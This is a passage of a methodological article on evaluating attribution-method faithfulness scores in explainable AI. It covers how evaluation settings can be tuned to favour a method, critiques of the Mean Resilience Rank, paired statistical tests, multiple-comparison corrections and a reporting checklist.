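| | KernelSHAP | 128.72 | 131.97 | 167.74 | 74.66 |

At the starting setting, Saliency already ranked first on three datasets and LRP on PneumoniaMNIST. In the other eight cases, the search had to move a method into first place, and it succeeded in three: LRP on MNIST, and Saliency and KernelSHAP on PneumoniaMNIST.

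PneumoniaMNIST is the only dataset where all three methods can win, but the evidence for two of those wins is weak. Saliency wins by 0.38 and KernelSHAP by 0.40, with no significance test for either. No method's score differs by more than 0.6 between the two settings, so a different selection of X-rays might have reversed either result. LRP's win by 8.44 on MNIST is much more convincing.

Saliency stays first in every reported comparison on FashionMNIST and ImageNet, but a search over settings can still make its lead look negligible. On ImageNet, the gap between the best and worst methods fell from 4.68 to 0.72 when the setting was chosen to favour KernelSHAP, a larger drop than a change of units would explain.

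With only three methods, it's hard to say how often this kind of search would succeed in a larger comparison. More methods would make first place harder to reach, but they would also add pairs with close scores that a small change in settings could reorder.

The paper has two inconsistencies that affect how to read these results. One is KernelSHAP's starting score on FashionMNIST, which is 21.45 here but 18.28 in the results for the first search. The lower figure is probably right, because KernelSHAP's 37.36 looks like the same test with twice as many measurements, and converting it back gives 18.34. Saliency ranks first with either starting score.

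The printed formula for inter-manipulation doesn't match the reported choices. With signs reversed, the setting reported for KernelSHAP on MNIST gives 12.07 + 9.72 − 11.53 = 10.26, while the one reported for Saliency would have given 43.73, so a search using that formula would have selected the Saliency setting instead. The reported choices fit a formula that uses the average of the rivals' scores instead of their sum. Using the average also makes more sense, because with two rivals the printed formula rewards a setting that merely raises every score by the same amount.

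### Nobody has to cheat

Suppose a researcher tests a new attribution method by blurring parts of the image, and the method scores badly. The researcher looks for a reason, finds a paper arguing that networks can still use information in blurred regions, and switches to noise. The method now wins, and the published article reports only the noise test, with a sound justification. The researcher believes the justification, but would probably not have looked for problems with blur if the method had won the first time.

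Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that flexible choices in statistical analysis create a multiple-comparisons problem even when researchers perform only one analysis, if different data would have led them to a different one. To estimate the effect on faithfulness scores, suppose three methods are equally good and each replacement value ranks them independently. A given method then comes first under at least one of three values with probability 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. With six values, the probability is 91%. Real settings are correlated, which lowers these numbers, but an evaluator also has more than one setting to choose.

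The number of combinations grows quickly. Adding two settings with three options each, such as the stopping point and the output to record (probability, logit or accuracy), turns 18 combinations into 18 × 3 × 3 = 162. The evaluator can compute all nine combinations of these two settings from the same stored outputs in seconds, without running the model again. A reader of the finished article cannot tell whether the researcher tried them unless the researcher fixed the settings in advance.

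### Averaging the ranks

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every allowed setting and averaging the ranks. They call the result the Mean Resilience Rank (MRR). For M methods,

MRR = (1 / |A|) × Σ R(a) / M

where |A| is the number of settings, the sum runs over all of them, and R(a) is a method's rank under setting a, from 0 for the lowest score to M − 1 for the highest. Since low scores are good here, so is a low MRR. With three methods it can't exceed 2/3, although the paper describes 1 as the worst value.

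| Dataset | LRP | KernelSHAP | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.22 ± 0.15 | 0.37 ± 0.33 | 0.41 ± 0.26 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.33 ± 0.00 | 0.22 ± 0.31 | 0.44 ± 0.31 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 0.21 ± 0.00 | 0.33 ± 0.27 | 0.37 ± 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.26 ± 0.00 | 0.33 ± 0.06 | 0.41 ± 0.33 |
| All four | 0.29 ± 0.14 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.41 ± 0.30 |

LRP and KernelSHAP are practically tied overall, with LRP slightly ahead and Saliency last. The 0.02 gap between the first two amounts to about four places in total over 72 rankings (18 settings on each of four datasets).

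The ± figures are standard deviations across settings, not the uncertainty of the averages. They overlap heavily, so a method with a better average can easily lose under a particular setting. Someone choosing between LRP and Saliency would learn more from a count of the settings in which LRP beat Saliency.

Some of the entries can't be right. A spread of ± 0.00 means the rank never changed, so the MRR must be 0, 0.33 or 0.67, which rules out 0.21 ± 0.00 and 0.26 ± 0.00. On FashionMNIST, 0.33 ± 0.00 would mean that LRP came second under every setting, but it came last under the starting setting.

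Saliency's place on ImageNet is also puzzling, because it wins all four reported comparisons yet has the worst MRR. For both to be true, its average rank in the other 14 settings would have to be about 1.6, where 2 is last. That is possible, but given the other errors, I wouldn't rely on this table to choose a method.

### Does averaging prevent manipulation?

The idea has some merit because a researcher can no longer make a method win by finding one lucky setting, and a method that beats its rivals under every setting still comes first. Wickstrøm and colleagues conclude that little room is left for manipulation. On their poster, they make the stronger claim that ranking removes the possibility of manipulation.

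The researcher chooses the set of allowed settings, and that choice can affect which method wins. On MNIST, a set containing one kind of noise and one kind of blur would leave Saliency and LRP tied, with one win each. Adding two more ranges of uniform noise would presumably put Saliency ahead, and adding two more widths of blur would put LRP ahead, though either addition would look like more thorough testing.

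The 18 settings already contain near-duplicates of this kind. Changing the step size barely affected the average outputs on MNIST. Normalisation may have no effect, since the paper's example, standardising an image's attributions by their mean and standard deviation, leaves the removal order unchanged. The 18 settings may therefore act more like three, one for each replacement value, and two of those values are noise.

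Wickstrøm and colleagues name the amount of computation as a drawback, but near-duplicates can share model outputs. Running every ImageNet combination separately takes about 1.4 million model runs for 100 images. Reusing outputs reduces this to about 400,000, because the curves with larger steps use every second or fourth point of the finest curve, and normalisation of this kind needs no new runs.

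Average ranks also depend on which methods are compared, as Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose method A beats method B under three of five settings, and B beats A under the other two. A has the better average rank, but adding a third method that ranks last in the first three settings and between B and A in the other two puts B ahead.

| Setting | Order, best first | Rank of A without C | Rank of B without C | Rank of A with C | Rank of B with C |
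|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| MRR | | **0.20** | 0.30 | 0.27 | **0.20** |

Adding C puts B ahead of A, although no score of A or B has changed. A researcher could therefore influence the result by choosing which other methods to include. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) found the same weakness in a standard significance test based on average ranks. In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* they recommend tests that use only the two methods being compared, such as the sign test, which counts how often each one wins. That would solve the problem with C, but a sign test across settings treats each setting as independent evidence, so it would still be misleading if many of the settings were near-duplicates.

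Ranks also discard the size of each win. KernelSHAP's lead of 0.40 on PneumoniaMNIST counts as much as LRP's lead of 8.44 on MNIST. If a setting can't distinguish the methods, they still get ranks of 0, 1 and 2, more or less at random.

### Settings that shouldn't count

A more basic problem is that some settings may be wrong for the task. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that zero is a poor replacement value for images with a black background, because it may leave the network's output unchanged. If someone includes it anyway, averaging doesn't correct the mistake, because the bad setting's scores still count toward the average. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) raise this concern in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, where they discuss averaging over analyses when the choices researchers treat as arbitrary may not be.

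Even valid settings may measure different things, as the two replacement values did in the two-feature model. Averaging the ranks there would tie Gradient×Input and Saliency, although each setting has a clear and correct winner. So I don't think the MRR's premise, that a method should do well across all settings, always holds.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) separate choices about what an explanation claims from choices about how to measure whether that claim is true. Averaging makes sense for measurement choices, for instance over several random draws of the same noise. They argue that evaluators should justify choices about what the explanation claims by its intended use. They leave open which kind of choice the replacement value is, and say it may depend on the setting and method.

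In Shanklin and colleagues' main example, the explanation's purpose does narrow the choice of reference. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed finding these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, and illustrated this with a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show applicants where they fell short of qualifying. Averaging over both references would mix in results from the less suitable one.

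### Showing every result

Instead of averaging, researchers can publish the result for every combination of settings, which psychologists call a multiverse analysis. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) adapts the idea to fairness scores in machine learning, including the choices made during evaluation. Readers get a distribution of scores, so they can discard settings they consider unsuitable and check whether the conclusion still holds. Researchers can still leave out inconvenient settings, but the omission is easier to spot in a list than in an average. The same argument applies to Duan and colleagues' Meta-Rank leaderboard, which pools results across networks and datasets.

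*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) repeats the warning about manipulation and adds that such manipulation can be unintentional. Møller and colleagues cite the warning as their reason for using two replacement values, zero for Deletion and blur for Insertion. They also tested three attribution methods on one network, a ConvNeXt, with the same replacement value for both scores. Ra-NEM is their own method. The combined score is Insertion minus Deletion, so higher is better.

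| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur | Zero for Deletion, blur for Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | **0.429** | **0.466** | **0.261** | **0.468** |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 |

Møller and colleagues conclude from the first three columns that the ranking appears stable. The last column comes from their main results for the same network, where Integrated Gradients overtakes RISE by 0.079. Ra-NEM ranks first in every column, possibly because its training used all three replacement values and directly optimised this kind of score.

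## Which statistics and which details should a study report?

One method may score higher than another only because of the particular images, trained networks or random draws in the experiment. Confidence intervals and significance tests address this sampling uncertainty. The lead may also depend on the replacement value, the patch size or another evaluation setting. A confidence interval computed under one setting can't show whether the lead holds under others, however many images are used. Finding out requires repeating the evaluation under those settings.

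*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* reports a result that depended on both which features were tested and how they were altered. The result had varied a lot with the random choice of 20 internal features of a language model, so a further experiment tested all 116. This removed that source of sampling uncertainty, and SHAP's correlation with the measured effects was 0.256 for a linear classifier and 0.279 for a small neural network. The correlation for the neural network was significant when the experimenters altered the features at the last token only, but not when they altered them at every token. A reader given only one of the two p-values couldn't tell that the other setting leads to a different answer.

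### A two-point lead

Suppose method A leads method B by an average of 2 points on 1,000 images, and the difference has a standard deviation of 20 points across images. The standard error of the average lead is 20/√1000 = 0.63 points. The 95% confidence interval is 2 ± 1.96 × 0.63, or 0.76 to 3.24, so A seems to outperform B.

Now suppose the 2 points are an average over five networks that differ only in their training seed, all scored on the same 1,000 images. From one network to another, A's lead has a standard deviation of 2 points. The two sources of variance add up:

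variance = 20²/1000 + 2²/5 = 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2

The standard error is now 1.10 and the interval runs from −0.15 to 4.15. Even this is too narrow, because five networks give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation between seeds. Using a t-distribution (with about nine degrees of freedom, by a common approximation) to account for this widens the interval to −0.48 to 4.48. Both intervals include zero, so we can no longer conclude that A is better.

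The next table shows what more data would do if the lead and both standard deviations stayed the same.

| Images | Seeds | Standard error | 95% interval, t-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.10 | −0.48 to 4.48 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.92 | −0.46 to 4.46 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.77 | 0.47 to 3.53 |

Ten times as many images hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the seeds.

The right interval depends on the claim. The narrow interval, computed from one network's scores, is enough for explaining that network. A claim that method A works better for ResNet-50s in general needs the wide interval, which requires scores from more than one network.

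### Scoring both methods on the same images

The calculation was a paired comparison because it started from the difference between A's and B's scores on each image. The model's output stays high for a long time on some images whichever method ranks the pixels, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared effect.

*Playing the Network Backward* reports Pixel Flipping scores over the first 20% of pixels of 6.43 for AttnLRP (95% interval 6.23 to 6.62) and 6.64 for the runner-up, another LRP variant (6.44 to 6.83). The intervals overlap, and if each method had been scored on its own set of images, the gap of 0.21 would be only about 1.5 standard errors. The paired test nevertheless found a significant difference. Two methods can therefore differ even when their intervals overlap, and a study that reports only one interval per method omits the interval for the difference, which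 readers need most.

The simplest paired test is the t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error. In the example with images alone, t = 2/0.63 = 3.2. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the rank total of A's wins with that of B's. It is less sensitive to a few extreme images, so it can favour a different method than the average does. If A is better by 1 point on nine images and worse by 20 on the tenth, B has the better average, but the Wilcoxon rank totals favour A by 45 to 10. A study should choose the test that matches its claim, which for most papers is a better average, so the t-test fits.

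Some outcomes are yes or no, such as whether the prediction flips once the top-ranked tokens are gone. McNemar's test then uses only the inputs on which the methods disagree. If A alone succeeds on b of them and B alone on c, the statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. With 60 wins against 40 it is 3.61, just short.

### Resampling images and seeds

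The bootstrap needs no formula for the standard error, which makes it useful for quantities such as a rank correlation between methods. The evaluator resamples the test images many times, recalculates the result each time, and takes the middle 95% of these results as the interval. *Playing the Network Backward* used 10,000 repetitions and drew the same images for every method each time, which keeps the comparison paired. With only 200 repetitions, each end of the interval depends on about five extreme values.

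These intervals account only for variation between images, since the study used one ready-made network per architecture. To include variation between seeds, the evaluator resamples the networks too, as Hase and colleagues did. With few seeds, this makes the interval too narrow. Resampling five networks understates the variance between them by a fifth on average, so in the example that variance would contribute 0.64 instead of 0.8. The interval would then run from almost exactly 0 to 4, which a careless reader might take as evidence that one method is better. With five seeds, it is safer to use the t-distribution and report all five results.

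### A hundred and five comparisons

Fifteen attribution methods form 105 pairs. If all fifteen were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about five significant differences on average.

Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false win. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and declares wins until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of declared wins that are false. The evaluator finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and declares wins for the i smallest p-values.

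Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) introduced *CASE*, a version of Grad-CAM that removes evidence shared with classes the network often confuses. To test its faithfulness, they removed the top-ranked 5% of pixels and measured how far the network's confidence fell. They compared CASE with five related methods on four networks, using a paired t-test for each comparison, and describe no correction for running 20 tests.

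Five of the 20 p-values are below 0.05. Two of these, 0.0057 and 0.0099, come from tests that CASE won on a ConvNeXt network. Both results remain significant after Holm's correction across the five tests on that network, but neither does when the correction covers all 20. Both remain significant with Benjamini–Hochberg across all 20. A study should therefore state which tests it corrected together, ideally before running them.

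Testing every method only against the best one, as *Playing the Network Backward* does, reduces the number of tests from 105 to 14. But the evaluator picks the best method using the same scores, so that method's score probably benefited from luck. Correcting for 14 tests is therefore slightly too lenient.

### How large is the difference?

A p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on 500 images of skin lesions, using Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction over all 21 pairs. XRAI, which adds up attributions over image regions, beat Grad-CAM by a median of 0.063, with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶. It beat a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients by only 0.044, but with a far smaller p-value, about 10⁻³⁸, because the differences were more consistent.

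Aksoy's scores measure localisation rather than faithfulness, because they compare each heatmap with a mask of the lesion, not with the network's behaviour. The statistics would work equally well for Deletion scores.

The study also shows again that tests leave out the effect of evaluation settings, in this case the brightness threshold that the evaluator has to choose to compare a heatmap with a mask. At a threshold of 0.3, XRAI beat LIME by 0.278 to 0.157, but at 0.7, LIME was ahead by 0.157 to 0.148.

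The simplest effect size is the average difference in the score's own units, with its sign and interval. Readers can sometimes work out a missing interval. CASE lowered ConvNeXt's confidence by 20.5 points on average and Ablation-CAM lowered it by 17.0, and the p-value of 0.0057 implies an interval of roughly 1 to 6 points for the difference. Readers also need the sign to catch mistakes about which method did better, because a p-value alone doesn't show this. The text of the paper, for example, lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on a VGG network, but its table shows Grad-CAM++ losing, with 10.2 points to CASE's 13.2.

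It also helps to report on what share of images the better method scores higher. In the worked example, A leads by an average of 2 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 20, so if they are roughly normal, A scores higher on only about 54% of images. Even if more data confirmed the lead, it would be little help in choosing a heatmap for a single image.

### Random controls under two replacements

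In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) combine a test for sampling uncertainty with a check on one setting. They keep the top-ranked 20% of a text's tokens, alter the rest, and measure how much of the model's original confidence remains. They repeat this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attribution beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

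They either delete the other tokens or replace them with tokens from other texts. Across seven language models and four English datasets, switching between the two methods moved the win rate for attention weights across their 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases. That count is a little hard to interpret, since a win rate can cross the threshold by moving from 56% to 54%, and the typical gap on short texts was under 2 points.

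The largest gap between deletion and replacement was for a Llama 3.2 model judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Plain gradients scored about 83% with both, so attention scored higher only with deletion.

With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method did worse than chance. A raw score can look excellent even when this happens. In a related test on sentences of written reasoning, one model had a comprehensiveness of 0.95, but the chosen sentences beat only 19% of random choices because removing almost anything lowered the model's confidence.

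The number of random sets limits what such a test can show. If r of M random sets do at least as well as the attribution, the p-value is

(1 + r) / (M + 1)

With 100 random sets, the number Basu and Chakraborty used for BERT, the p-value can't fall below 0.0099. They apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction with a limit of 0.10. If the correction covers all the texts in a dataset, it can't declare any of them significant unless at least a tenth reach that minimum. This probably explains why 17 of their 20 BERT results show 0% of texts as significant, while the lowest of the other three is 11.4%. A zero may therefore reflect too few random sets rather than a bad attribution. Testing the average over all texts avoids the problem.

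### Who has asked for fuller reporting

Basu and Chakraborty recommend removing features in at least two ways, comparing the results with random sets, and treating disagreement between the removal methods as real uncertainty. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) blames many of the field's problems on incomplete reporting and offers a template, modelled on the "model cards" that describe trained models, for studies that introduce a new score. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and found no standard protocol.

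The most detailed proposal for users of attributions is the ten-item checklist that Sarpong and Commey published in July 2026. It covers:

- the model and the output it explains
- the features, and any smoothing or rescaling of the heatmap
- the reference input
- what it means for a feature to be absent
- the path or sampling scheme
- the mathematical properties the method satisfies
- sample sizes, seeds and variance
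- a check that the heatmap changes when the model's weights are randomised
- one score for faithfulness and one for stability
- known weaknesses in the given setting.

Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist is thorough about computing heatmaps but much less thorough about scoring them. It doesn't require studies to report the replacement value, step size or stopping point used for the score. Their example of a complete report gives an Insertion score of 0.74 for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50, but omits those settings, the number of images and any interval. Another laboratory could use that report to reproduce the heatmaps but not the score.

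Nobody seems to have counted how many attribution papers report intervals or full settings. The closest figures are old and cover machine learning in general. *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (2018) found that 32% of the papers it reviewed gave confidence intervals and 3% ran formal tests against a suitable baseline. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) searched 194 conference papers from 2017 and found that 11 contained the words "confidence interval" and another 11 mentioned a statistical test. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) covers explanation research but looked at a different practice, finding that 0.7% of papers test explanations on people.

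### A list for faithfulness scores

The table adds the items missing from the checklist. Each is included because a score would be impossible to reproduce or easy to misread without it.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Where the network came from, how many training runs, and any runs left out | One network supports claims about that network only, and dropping failed runs hides variation |
| Number of inputs, how the researcher chose them, and the share of each class | Scores can differ sharply between classes |
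| Settings of each attribution method, and how many the researcher tried | A method with more attempts has more chances to do well |
| How the heatmap became a ranking, including signs and sums within patches | Taking absolute values can change which patch goes first |
| Replacement value, in the units the network receives | The word "black" isn't enough: Poolpol and colleagues set it to −10, outside the range of their test images |
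| Patch size, step size and stopping point | Each can change the order of methods |
| Output recorded: probability, logit or accuracy | They give different weight to different parts of the curve |
| Formula for the final number, with its scale | A score measured in steps roughly halves when the steps double in size |
| Prompt, for a language model | The wording can reverse a ranking |
| Score of the random control, and number of random orderings | A good-looking score may be no better than chance |
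| Difference between methods, its interval, and what varied in computing it | An interval over images says nothing about seeds |
| Every comparison made, and the correction | Readers can't otherwise judge a small p-value |
| Results under each setting, listed separately | An average such as the Mean Resilience Rank hides which setting favours which method |
| Each method's score on each input, as a data file | Other researchers can then run their own paired tests |

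Even a seemingly minor detail, such as the choice of prompt, can change which method scores higher. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests of GPT-2 on film reviews, attention had a win rate of 72.7% and gradients 62.0% with a standard prompt. With a shorter prompt, gradients led by 55.2% to 43.4%.

A study should also report its class mix. Melanomas make up 33% of Aksoy's 500 images but 11% of the full test set. Oversampling melanomas is a reasonable way to get enough of them, but the averages then describe a population in which they are three times as common as in the test set.

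A study should also report its formula for the area under a curve. Aksoy measures the area between thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95, a width of 0.9, without dividing by that width. LIME's score is 0.1565 at each of the three thresholds shown, yet its area is 0.1409, which is 10% lower. For LIME, this difference comes entirely from the missing division, though the paper presents it as a finding about thresholds.

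### The cost

Most of the list takes little extra computation, because the bootstrap, the paired tests and the corrections reuse scores that the evaluator already has. A data file for 15 methods, 1,000 images and five seeds holds only 75,000 numbers.

Extra settings and seeds add computing time. Evaluating 15 methods and ten random orderings on 1,000 images, with Deletion and Insertion curves of 50 steps each, takes 2.5 million model runs, or about 42 minutes on a processor that handles 1,000 images a second. Using three replacement values, two patch sizes and five networks trained with different seeds multiplies this by 30, to about 21 hours. Testing all six settings on one network and only the main setting on the other four takes about 7 hours. This smaller design still measures how scores vary across settings and across seeds, but it can't show whether the effect of a setting changes with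 the seed.

Computing the heatmaps can take longer than scoring them. In *Playing the Network Backward*, KernelSHAP needed 6.7 seconds per image, or over 9 hours for 1,000 images and five networks. The evaluator can reuse the same heatmaps for every replacement value. The paper's experiments took about 450 GPU-hours in total, including a search over attribution settings.

The problem is harder for large language models. Basu and Chakraborty's 50 random sets make each evaluation take about 50 times as much compute as a single score, though their whole study, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, took only about 200 GPU-hours. Most researchers can't train five copies of such a model to measure the effect of the seed, but they can still report a valid interval over texts if they limit the claim to the model they tested.

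Sometimes a study has already done the training needed to compare seeds. Williamson and colleagues trained a DenseNet with five seeds to check whether heatmaps for different classes differ, but they didn't report the confidence test on those five networks. Running the test would have taken little extra compute and given a first estimate of how much CASE's faithfulness varies between seeds.

### Fixing settings in advance

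The surest way to avoid the problem that Gelman and Loken describe is to write a plan before computing any scores, and preferably to post it publicly with a date. The plan should name the methods, the data, one main setting, the other settings to try, the statistical test and its correction, and a rule for excluding failed training runs. Researchers can still explore settings outside the plan afterwards if they label those results exploratory.

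Some of these practices are already in use. CASE can produce an empty heatmap when two classes share nearly all their evidence. Williamson and colleagues checked for nearly empty heatmaps using a limit they set before looking at the results, then repeated the check with a stricter and a looser limit. None of the 4,774 heatmaps was nearly empty under any of the three limits.

*Playing the Network Backward* chose each method's attribution settings on 50 images and reported scores on 565 others, using the same selection rule for every method. Scoring on separate images keeps a setting that did well by chance on the first 50 from inflating the final score. The search was still unequal, because the paper's own method had 672 candidate settings on the vision transformer, while SmoothGrad had 3 and KernelSHAP had 1.

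The selection rule also made a large difference. The paper's own method scored 7.48 on Pixel Flipping when the rule favoured heatmaps that matched the object, and improved to 6.78 when the rule favoured faithfulness. The gap is about four times the margin of error on the first score, so reporting both scores was important.

A plan can also set how much data to collect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 2 points, a study needs a standard error of about 0.71. With the standard deviations from the worked example, that would take about 37 training seeds with 1,000 images, or about 10 with 4,000 images. The second option is probably better, since scoring another 3,000 images usually takes far less compute than training 27 more networks.

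Planning the evaluation in advance doesn't help much if the researcher already knows which replacement value suits the new method, since the plan can name that value. To avoid this, the researcher can take the main setting from a rival method's paper, or let someone who hasn't seen any scores choose it based on what the explanation is for.
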